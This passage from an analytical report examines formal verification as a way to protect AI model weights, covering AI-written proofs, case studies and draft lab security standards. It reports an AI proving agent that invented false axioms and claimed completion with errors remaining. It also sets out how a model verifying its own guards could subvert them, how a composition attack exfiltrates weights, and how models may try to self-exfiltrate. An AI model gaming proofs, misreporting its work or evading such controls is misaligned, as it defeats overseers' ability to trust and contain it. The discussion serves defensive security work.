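Donaldson is a credible source for the view that it would, because he worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years before moving to *fuzzing*, which runs software on huge numbers of random inputs. People kept asking him whether they could trust the compilers that translated the GPU programs he had verified. An undergraduate in his group built a fuzzer for those compilers, and it found more than 50 bugs. A later tool, GraphicsFuzz, found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver the team tested. One of these bugs let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung phone. Fuzzers work on programs with millions of lines, where proof is infeasible, and the bugs they report are usually real.

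The essay on cyber resilience adds two objections. First, memory errors account for about 70 percent of security vulnerabilities, and rewriting software in a memory-safe language removes most of them without any proofs. Second, verified software may go unused. The verified TLS library miTLS works differently from the popular OpenSSL, so developers would have to rewrite their applications to adopt it. At an AI lab where researchers keep copies of the weights on laptops, finding and deleting those copies will also do more for security than a proof about the hypervisor.

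Supporters have replied on cost, but their figures are shaky. In 2009, Heiser put the cost of verifying seL4 at $6 million and the cost of certifying it to a high level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, at $87 million, assuming $10,000 per line of code for certification. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy*, a 2019 slide deck, put seL4 at $400 per line and Integrity, a kernel certified to roughly that level, at $1,000. Verification is cheaper in both comparisons, by a factor of about 14 in the first and 2.5 in the second. The same slides put a fast kernel with neither proof nor certificate at $100 per line. For a lab that doesn't need a certificate, that kernel is the relevant comparison, and seL4 costs about four times as much.

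Amazon's reply is stronger because it concerns a system in heavy use. Changes to the old authorization engine already went through tests, several code reviews, a central security team and outside penetration testers. By 2019 its engineers felt that this process was reaching its limit, and they struggled to convince themselves that complex changes were safe to deploy. The new engine handles a billion requests per second and makes each decision three times as fast as the old one. Some of that gain probably came from rewriting decade-old code, and nobody built an unverified replacement for comparison. The Project Everest team also claims that proofs save labour by letting a few experts deliver quality that would normally take a much larger team.

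Amazon used testing as well as proof. Before the launch, its engineers ran the new engine alongside the old one and compared their answers on 10^15 real requests. The comparison exposed rare cases in which the specification did not match the old engine's behavior, and the team went through eight versions before the two agreed on everything.

Much of Amazon's return came from being able to change the engine often and safely. A lab's key loader or release service may change only a few times a year, so the lab would gain less speed. It would be paying mainly for the guarantee, which is worth more when a single error could expose the weights.

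## Has AI made proofs cheaper?

AI has greatly reduced the time it takes to write proofs for code that already has a precise specification. In 2026, AI agents wrote proofs in hours or weeks that would have taken specialists months or years. People still have to decide what to prove, and on at least one large project this took most of their effort. Anthropic and Google DeepMind produced some of the main results, but they verified other people's software, not the systems that protect their own model weights.

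### Why nobody has to trust the prover

Language models make convincing mistakes, but these do little harm in a proof assistant such as Lean, because a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. For example, the approval service has the invariant that every open session has a live grant. A proof of this must cover *approve*, *open*, *read* and *expire*. If a model's proof omits *expire*, or asserts without justification that *expire* closes the sessions, the kernel rejects it. The model can try repeatedly, since only an accepted proof counts. Developers also use the kernel's verdicts in training. Metz, in the New York Times, describes how a system learns to write better Lean code by trial and error.

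The kernel can check proofs that no person could read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared full confidence in the proof the next day.

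Kernels can have bugs too. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug in Lean's kernel that briefly let through an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem, in the summer of 2026. The usual protection is to run the proof through several kernels written in different programming languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. Slides from Lean (2026) note that a disagreement between two kernels can expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Verifiers that rely on an SMT solver require more trust, because the solver is a large program and they usually accept its answer without a separate check.

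### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel compares a proof with a formal statement, but it has no way to compare the statement with what the lab meant. Suppose a model writes this for the approval service:

```
def live (g : Grant) (now : Time) : Prop := g.start ≤ now

theorem read_needs_grant (s : State) (p : Person) :
    Reachable s → CanRead s p →
    ∃ g ∈ s.grants, g.person = p ∧ live g s.now
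```

The theorem is that in every state the service can reach, anyone who can read the file has a live grant. It looks right even though the definition above omits the condition `now < g.expires`, and so counts any grant that has started as live, including one that has expired. If the service keeps old grants on file and continues to honour them, the theorem is true and Lean accepts the proof, but a contractor whose grant expired last year can still read the weights.

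Mathematicians can often check a formal statement of a theorem against an existing one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of AI agents proved the theorem in Lean in a little under two weeks, using only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the statement they proved matched the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. No library contains an agreed statement of what a lab's approval service should do.

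Even in mathematics, somebody has to check a new statement. A week after Alpöge's announcement, nobody outside his team had reported confirming that the theorem at the top of his file correctly stated the Riemann Hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. When Succinct used Claude to formalise a cryptographic argument, people spent most of their effort on the statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. The reviewers still found this much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand.

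### Half a day and $467

VeriBench tests models on writing Lean programs together with their specifications and proofs. In early results reported in *Can we secure AI with formal methods*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code compiled on only 12.5 percent of the tasks. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert as "project manager".

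In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) verified curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve cryptography library that Signal uses. Inc. Russia describes this work as verification of the Signal messaging protocol, and reports that an AI tool did in half a day, for less than $500, what had taken three specialists five months. The paper does not cover verification of the protocol, which determines what keys and messages two phones exchange.

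Their system, CryptoProver, directs a coding agent and checks its work with Verus, a verifier for Rust code. People supplied the contracts for the library's public functions, the basic definitions, 48 axioms and the order in which to verify the modules. The agent then wrote all the intermediate specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99. Verus accepted the whole library without any change to its executable code.

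Sun and colleagues say that the two times are not directly comparable. The 11.4 hours exclude the time people spent preparing everything on that list, and the five months are calendar time rather than hours worked. They had also tuned the system on this library. An earlier campaign on the library had an easier task, with the intermediate specifications given, but took 52.2 hours and cost $1,452. They still expect a large saving in human labour, which seems right, though nobody has measured it.

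In the earlier campaign, the agent reported that it had proved 97.1 percent of the library. An audit found that 11 of its claimed proofs relied on axioms it had invented, 10 of which were false. One of these axioms was that any string of bytes correctly encodes any point on the curve. Five other proofs broke neighbouring modules.

The agent's instructions had forbidden both, but only as text in the prompt. A program enforced just one rule, that the specification must not change, and that rule held through all 451 rounds. Sun and colleagues therefore turned the other rules into automatic checks and started each task in a fresh session. In fresh sessions, the same model found correct versions of all 11 properties and proved them for $45. Without the new system, it worked on the main task for over seven hours, cost $1,117.17 and reported that it had finished when seven errors remained.

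CryptoProver also verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher in 15 minutes for $4.14, after people had written and checked a formal version of the published standard. Cryptography suits AI provers partly because such standards already specify the correct result in detail. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes AI agents helping with the SymCrypt proofs, which also start from standards. Access rules for model weights are rarely based on a comparable standard.

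### The Signal protocol

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof about the Signal protocol. Its system, AlphaProof Code, used agents running on a Gemini model to verify libsignal, the library inside the Signal app. The agents verified the code as compiled for 64-bit Arm processors, so the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that agents first wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, registers and memory, and of how Linux runs a program. People and agents then drafted specifications of Signal's cryptography. This led to about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines connect that reasoning to the individual instructions in the compiled program.

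The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Human experts reviewed every specification, and agents flagged about 1 percent of the codebase for people to examine again. The proved properties include the protection of messages before and after someone temporarily compromises a device. To test the method, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and the system proved both altered versions insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications exclude those two bugs, but weaker evidence that they exclude unknown kinds of bugs.

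Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proof relies on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust, and that it assumes the low-level cryptographic components satisfy their contracts. Sun and colleagues verified a component of this kind, but one result concerns Rust source code and the other Arm machine code. To combine them, someone would have to show that the contract proved in one implies the contract assumed in the other.

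Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller portions of the code before DeepMind's project, and that Google would not say what the project cost. Four weeks is very fast for a proof of this size, but without the computing bill, outsiders cannot tell how much cheaper it was. DeepMind's researchers wrote that most of their effort went into specifications, and that once proofs become cheap, "the hard question is what to prove", as Tom's Hardware quotes them.

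### Turning fuzz tests into specifications

Anthropic and Theorem, a start-up that verifies software, found a way to obtain many specifications without writing each one from scratch. In October 2026 they reported proofs for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. An entry point here is a place where outside data enters the library, and the projects already had fuzz tests for them. A simple, invented one looks like this:

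```
int fuzz(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    decode_image(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer reports any input that crashes the decoder, so the test already implies the specification that no input should crash it. Claude turned tests like this into formal statements about *every* input that meets stated conditions, such as a maximum size, and then wrote the proofs. RBC-Ukraine reports that the proof assistant Rocq checked them. Rocq could confirm that each proof established its statement, but not that the original test exercised the right part of the library.

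The proofs are about compiled machine code for RISC-V processors. This choice was probably attractive because such proofs don't rely on the compiler being correct, and because one model of the instructions works for libraries written in different languages. But most servers have x86 or Arm processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions. The proofs therefore don't cover the programs on those servers, although a mistake in the source code would usually affect the RISC-V version too.

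Claude also found bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of them for years. In one decompression routine, a counter could fall below zero and cause a write outside the permitted memory. A flaw in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so a fuzzer that tries mostly small files would be very unlikely to reach it. Other bugs included a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, and an out-of-bounds read that depended on the order of operations on open files.

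Not crashing is a weak property. A decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it, and so would a key service that gave its keys to anyone who sent a correctly formatted request. Still, attackers often get in through crashes and memory errors in code that reads files or messages, so a lab would benefit from such proofs for its own parsers.

The programs also had to be single-threaded (doing one thing at a time) and statically linked (with all their library code included in one file). They ran in a model of Linux, not on Linux itself. Proofs about such programs can't reveal the ordering bugs that threaten a lab's approval or key service.

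RBC-Ukraine also reports that Claude fixed bugs it found and produced new proofs for the updated software. If this works more widely, it could matter more than the effort needed for the first proof, because small changes to verified code have sometimes taken months to re-verify. Sun and colleagues call the maintainability of their own generated proofs an open question.

### Using an older program as the specification

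Sometimes an existing program or proof already defines the right answer. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a system that takes definitions and theorems in Rocq and automatically generates the condition that any correct Lean translation must satisfy. AI then writes the translation and proves that it meets the condition. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* reports 1,276 translated problems and Theorem's estimate that the work would have taken people about 2.7 person-years.

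*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a larger port, in which one author directed many coding agents in parallel to move CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. CompCert is a verified C compiler that originally took 6 person-years. The author could not just give each agent a module, because definitions and proofs throughout the compiler depend on one another. If one agent translates a definition badly, others build on it before anyone notices. The port saved time, but it started with a finished design and finished proofs, which the original team did not have.

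A lab could use this approach when it replaces an old service with a faster or safer one. The proof would show that the new service gives the same answers as the old one, so if the old service accepts expired grants, the new one will too.

### C code, chip designs and operating systems

Most of the code that an AI cluster runs on is older and messier than a cryptographic library. HighVoltage, a project by Galois and the AI company Math, Inc., will test whether AI can verify some of it. RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology conceived and funded the project. HighVoltage targets the roughly 1,200 lines of C in the Linux kernel that perform the handshake for WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted network connections. Kubernetes clusters and large private networks use WireGuard, so the result would be directly relevant to the kind of infrastructure labs run.

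Galois' *High Voltage* explains that Galois will use established tools in Rocq, while Math, Inc. attempts the same task with newer tools in Lean. Both want to prove that the code follows the protocol and never makes a memory error. At seL4's rate, verifying 1,200 lines would take nearly three person-years. The project aims to finish in days or weeks. If it fails, the partners plan to publish where the tools or models fell short. They call either outcome a win, which overstates the value of a failure, but a detailed account of one on real kernel code would be useful. Galois has not reported any results so far.

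The start-up Harmonic has extended its prover, Aristotle, from mathematics to C and to Verilog, a language for chip designs, CNA reported in late October. The American fusion laboratory DIII-D said that Aristotle recreated some of its reactor's control software in four hours from a single research paper and a 254-word prompt. Chip makers including Nvidia are testing the product, according to Inc. Russia. Nvidia's venture capital arm is an investor in Harmonic. If Aristotle can handle large Verilog designs, it might help with the chip blocks that engineers now verify one at a time. However, these claims come from Harmonic and one of its users, and there are no published proofs to examine.

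Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof of the teaching kernel xv6 remains the best result with AI agents for a whole operating system. Sun and colleagues also mention KVerus, another AI proof system, which its developers have applied to real kernel code. No comparable result seems to exist for a hypervisor, which would also need a proof of noninterference and a far more detailed hardware model.

Benchmarks don't establish how close the tools are. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* reports that the company's own product scored 94 percent on 100 tasks from real software, against 69 percent for Aristotle and 65 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but the company sells one of the tools compared. Many benchmarks also supply a finished statement and require only a proof, so they don't test writing the statement, which has become the most expensive part of the job.

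### Warnings from people who sell proofs and tests

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein worked on the seL4 proofs and now run Proofcraft, a verification company. According to Inc. Russia's summary of their view, they warn that developers may get a false sense of security when AI writes the specifications as well. The grant that never expires in the Lean example is the kind of mistake they have in mind. A person who writes a specification also thinks about the design. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how engineers modelled a rule for account balances on a blockchain before anyone had implemented it, and found a flaw in the rule within a few weeks. If AI had written a specification that matched the flawed rule, perhaps nobody would have noticed the flaw.

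DeepMind's researchers largely agree. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that one of them, Swarat Chaudhuri, told Wired he doesn't want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to sitting an exam one has written oneself. He wants a middle course, as on the Signal project, where models helped draft the specifications and people reviewed them all. This addresses Andronick and Klein's concern only if the reviewers understand what they approve, which gets harder as the specifications get longer.

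Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, raised a different objection, telling reporters that a proof gives no protection against hardware failures or users' mistakes. According to Inc. Russia, his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further flaws in the verified code. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Antithesis (2026) also advertises its tests as a check on coding agents, which it says try to cheat, for example by deleting tests.

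Wilson is right about the gaps, and the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found around verified servers support him. The image decoder is a good reply, because a proof attempt there exposed a flaw that years of testing had missed. The start-up &Truth, which has raised $70 million to automate verification, overstates the case for proof. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sergey, compares verification to the calculations engineers do before building a bridge. Bridge engineers know what load a bridge must carry, but Metz points out that software designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application. Sun joined &Truth in August, and her co-author Clark Barrett is a co-founder, so both have a commercial interest in their results on curve25519-dalek.

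### When the model proves its own guard

A lab might ask its newest model to verify the approval service and key loader that protect that model's own weights. The kernel would reject a wrong step whether it came from dishonesty or carelessness, so this arrangement isn't circular. To weaken the protections, the model would have to work around the kernel. It could leave a condition out of a definition, add a false axiom, exploit a bug in the checker, or change the code in a way that the theorem doesn't cover. Sun's agents invented axioms and broke other modules without any apparent plan to deceive, which she and her colleagues attribute mainly to overlong sessions. A lab should expect at least as much of this behavior from a model that would benefit from weaker protections.

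| Part of the work | What the checker settles | What a person still has to review |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of the proof | Every step follows from the ones before it | Nothing, if several independent kernels accept the proof on machines the model can't alter |
| Main theorem | The proof establishes it | Whether it rules out the thefts the lab cares about |
| Definitions | They are well formed | Whether words such as "live" and "approved" have their intended meaning |
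| Axioms | The proof uses only those on a list | Whether each one is true |
| Model of the hardware and other services | Nothing about the real ones | Whether the model matches what the lab runs |
| Changes to the code | The new code still satisfies the theorem | Any new behaviour that the theorem doesn't cover |

The last row is easy to neglect. Tom's Hardware notes that the Signal proof probably wouldn't catch extra code in the app that copied a user's messages. Similarly, a model could add a diagnostic feature that makes the key loader write keys to a log, and every theorem about who may *request* a key would still be true. The lab can avoid much of this risk by following Sun and colleagues, who didn't let the agent change executable code.

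A person has to read far less than the model writes, but still a lot. The 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proof are about 0.4 percent of the total. At 100 lines an hour, reading them once would take one reviewer 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. An approval service should need a much shorter specification, which is another reason to keep the service simple.

The lab also has to interpret failures. If the model reports that it couldn't prove a property, the proof may be hard or the guard may have a vulnerability. A model that found the vulnerability could conceal it and exploit it later. CryptoProver accepts a contract as false only when the agent supplies a machine-checked counterexample, but no check can force an agent to reveal a counterexample it has found. For the few components that guard the weights, the lab should give every unproved property to a different model,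 preferably another company's, and to a human expert, and treat the property as false until one of them proves it.

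## Do AI labs and security standards use formal verification?

Some AI labs use formal verification, but there seems to be no public example of a lab using it to prove anything about the systems that guard its model weights. The newest draft security standards for AI infrastructure don't require such proofs. RAND recommends formal methods, but only for parts of one unusually restricted kind of data centre.

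### What labs prove and what they rent

Anthropic has published proofs about open-source libraries and FlashProve, and Google DeepMind has published proofs about Signal's encryption library. Either company could probably verify a key loader or an approval service, but neither company's published work shows that it has done so.

Microsoft and Google both run clouds and train AI models, so their work on network verification may well cover some of the machines that train those models. But it doesn't show who can read the models' weights.

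A lab without its own cloud can rent verified components. Amazon's solver checks for public access to files stored in S3, and the Nitro Isolation Engine is already on in Graviton5 servers.

When a lab rents formally verified cloud infrastructure, the proof covers the property that the provider cares about. Amazon, for example, wants to show that one customer's virtual machine can't read another customer's memory. The lab also needs to know that an uncleared researcher can't read a weight file, and Amazon's proof doesn't cover this because the researcher and the file belong to the same customer. Only the lab can write that specification, because only the lab knows who should have access.

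OpenAI says it checks its own defences with various kinds of testing. It may also use formal methods without disclosing them, since labs publish little about their security and a list of proved properties would help attackers work out which properties had not been proved. For example, an engineer could run a solver over a lab's firewall rules every night without anyone outside the company knowing.

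### What the standards ask for

Four documents from 2026 describe how to protect model weights or the data centres that hold them. Thiergart and colleagues drafted the SL5 Standard. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is a draft prepared for NIST, the US standards agency. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) is a framework for stopping organised criminals and insiders. RAND also proposed the secure inference data centre, which is meant to withstand the most capable states.

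| Document | What it contains | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 Standard, March 2026 | Partial draft with 43 controls | Not required |
| NIST draft, July 2026 | Analysis of threats, with basic recommendations | Not mentioned |
| RAND's SL3 framework, August 2026 | 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack | Not mentioned in RAND's summary |
| RAND's secure inference data centre, August 2026 | Design proposal | Recommended for protocols between partitions and for the most critical components |

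RAND's older scale, from 2024, defines each security level by the attackers a lab can stop. That definition does not specify what evidence a lab needs to claim a level, and a proof could be part of it.

### The SL5 draft

The SL5 draft best shows what security specialists currently ask of a lab. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for their contributions, though neither necessarily endorses the result. They also thank Evan Miyazono, who argued in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* (2025) that developers should use formal verification much more widely because it gives guarantees that AI systems often lack.

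The draft takes each control from NIST's general catalogue of security measures and adds guidance for AI labs. Several controls cover mechanisms that would suit a proof, but the draft relies on other kinds of evidence:

| Control | What a lab has to ensure | Evidence or safeguard in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Dual authorisation, AC-3(2) | Two people approve sensitive operations on protected models | Split cryptographic keys or an approval workflow |
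| Preventing exfiltration, SC-7(10) | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold weights | Regular attempts to get data out |
| Hardware separation, SC-49 | The accelerator denies the host access to sensitive memory | Tests on a sample of chips before the lab accepts them |
| Code authentication, SI-7(15) | Only signed code runs, and a compromised host can't misuse approved operations | Suggested methods include "verified" accelerator programs |
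| Encryption in transit, SC-8(1) | Nobody can read or alter traffic between sites | Certified encryptors from two suppliers, one after the other |

Such evidence can miss flaws in dual authorisation. An auditor could watch the approval service refuse a request with one approval and accept a request with two, and conclude that the control works. But the service might still act on out-of-date approvals, as the two-person rule did before its repair. The draft requires at least one approver to be a specially vetted weight custodian, but vetting doesn't prevent this flaw.

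The code authentication control comes closest to asking for a proof. Thiergart and colleagues worry about *composition attacks*, in which someone combines harmless operations to do something harmful. Suppose an accelerator accepts two signed operations:

1. *Add* adds two arrays of numbers and stores the result in protected memory as an output.
2. *Export* sends an output to the host.

A compromised host can combine the two operations to read the weights out of the accelerator, although neither operation can do this by itself. The host uses *add* to add the weights to an array of zeros, which produces an exact copy labelled as an output. The *export* operation then sends the copy to the host, and both signatures remain valid throughout.

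One remedy in the draft is for firmware to check that operations run in an approved order. Another is to use only *fused kernels*, accelerator programs (unrelated to operating-system kernels) that each combine many operations, so the host can't rearrange the steps inside. The draft suggests allowing only fused kernels that have been verified not to leak data, alone or in combination. It doesn't specify a method, so careful testing might count as verification.

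A program that gives useful answers can't satisfy full noninterference, so a formal proof would also need a more precise requirement, such as a limit on how many bytes each run may release and to whom. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether fusing kernels or checking the order of operations is practical for ordinary work such as training.

For encryption between sites, the draft relies on redundancy rather than formal proof. Data passes through two encryptors from different manufacturers, so a mistake in one doesn't expose the traffic as long as the other works. This takes less work than proving a commercial encryptor correct, and it also protects against a supplier that has tampered with its own device. It works less well if both manufacturers use the same faulty library or misread the standard in the same way.

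The SL5 draft explicitly mentions formal methods only in text copied from NIST. That text discusses control SA-17, which requires a developer to supply a design specification and a security architecture, and it refers readers to other standards for information on "formal policy models" and "formal and informal correspondence". A formal policy model is a mathematical specification of what a system may allow. Formal correspondence is a proof that a more detailed description satisfies that model, much like refinement. NIST's catalogue also has optional additions to SA-17 that require both, but the SL5 draft doesn't select them. The draft's own advice on SA-17 is mainly about supply chains.

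The omission doesn't mean that Thiergart and colleagues rejected formal methods, since their draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and the full standard will build on existing US government requirements. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. But large proofs have usually taken years too, so if labs will need any at SL5, this draft would have been a sensible place to ask for them.

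### NIST and RAND

Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with the supercomputers used in science, for which NIST already has security guidance. They describe 14 groups of threats and challenges, from malicious prompts to flaws in firmware. Their recommendations include stronger gateways, continuous checks of identity and permissions, and human approval for critical actions.

They also recommend "verification-by-design", which they define as "rigorous testing, monitoring, and compliance checks" from the start of development. This isn't formal verification, despite the similar name.

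Similarly, Guo and Tomlinson describe a hardware root of trust as inherently trusted and rely on it to check the software that runs afterwards. They don't ask for evidence that the root of trust's own code is correct, although every later check depends on that code.

The NIST draft, published for comment in July 2026, covers only the computing environment, not buildings, power supplies or staff. NIST intends the draft as groundwork for later guidelines, which could still include a role for proofs. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centres still lack established security standards.

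RAND's SL3 framework is meant for more immediate use. RAND adapted the framework's 262 controls from the same NIST catalogue and expects labs to be able to phase them in over six to 12 months. That is too short for a traditional proof about a large program, but long enough to start running solver checks on access policies and firewall rules. A lab could offer the results as evidence that a control works, whether or not the framework asks for them.

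In June 2026, RAND researchers examined whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure" the infrastructure that AI runs on, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a discussion page named after their report. RAND's design for a secure inference data centre tentatively suggests that formal methods could do so, at least for systems that rarely change.

RAND also funded Galois' *HighVoltage*, an experiment meant to show that AI can help verify critical infrastructure at commercial speed. The funding suggests that RAND did not consider the question settled.

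### Why adoption may be slow

A lab's software changes faster than most software with published proofs. Guo and Tomlinson observe that data centres often adopt AI hardware, software and tools faster than anyone can develop security procedures for them. A proof about a training program might be out of date within a day, and the researchers who changed the program would have no reason to wait for a new proof.

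This excuse is weaker for the systems closest to the weights. The SL5 draft lets researchers and AI models try out unreviewed code in confined environments on the wider protected network, but the machines that hold the weights run only a minimal set of approved programs. Engineers must test and sign each program before it runs there, and nobody may write code interactively on those machines. The code closest to the weights should therefore change slowly enough for proofs to be practical.

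Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features for accelerator chips take years to develop and have to be part of the design before manufacturing begins. A lab that wants a verified memory controller therefore has to persuade the manufacturer while engineers are still working out the architecture, and probably has to commit to buying chips that don't exist yet.

Few people can do formal verification. The summary of Miyazono's 2025 talk refers to a "current scarcity of qualified specialists", and Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* says the most powerful techniques became much harder to apply as software grew more complicated. According to both, better tools should help, and AI already writes many proofs, but people still have to write or review the specifications. The engineers who know a lab's approval service rarely have experience with proof assistants,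 and a newly hired proof expert would have to learn how the service works.

Labs may also see little commercial reason to start using formal verification. The SL5 draft requires labs to buy encryptors certified to a particular standard, so manufacturers need the certificate to sell to labs that follow the draft. The draft creates no similar demand for proofs. An engineer who proposes a six-month proof project has to justify it on technical grounds alone, in competition with projects that satisfy a listed requirement. If a standard required a checked design of the approval service, for example, the engineer could cite that requirement, even if the standard let the lab choose the tool.

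The best argument for delaying formal verification is that attackers have easier ways in. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, a law firm's summary of RAND's 2024 report, lists the use of compromised credentials as one of nine categories of attack. Attackers can also exploit known software flaws. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a national programme, lists vulnerabilities that already have a patch first among the ways to run unauthorised code. A lab that takes weeks to install patches should fix that before paying for a formal proof.

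People may remain a weak point even at the highest security level. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to vet staff in five tiers and to require two authorised people in the most sensitive areas. But they doubt private background checks are good enough against a major state, and suggest that labs may need government help. Proofs about the software won't stop two planted employees from approving a theft together.

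This argument is weaker when the insider is an AI model. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents as insiders, and Thiergart and colleagues list models that try to copy themselves out of the lab as a threat, though they leave defences specific to such models for later versions. A lab can't run a background check on a model. It can test how the model behaves, but the model may behave differently once it has more access. The lab therefore has to depend more on technical limits than it would with a human employee, and a capable model can try thousands of unusual sequences of requests to find one that those limits don't block.
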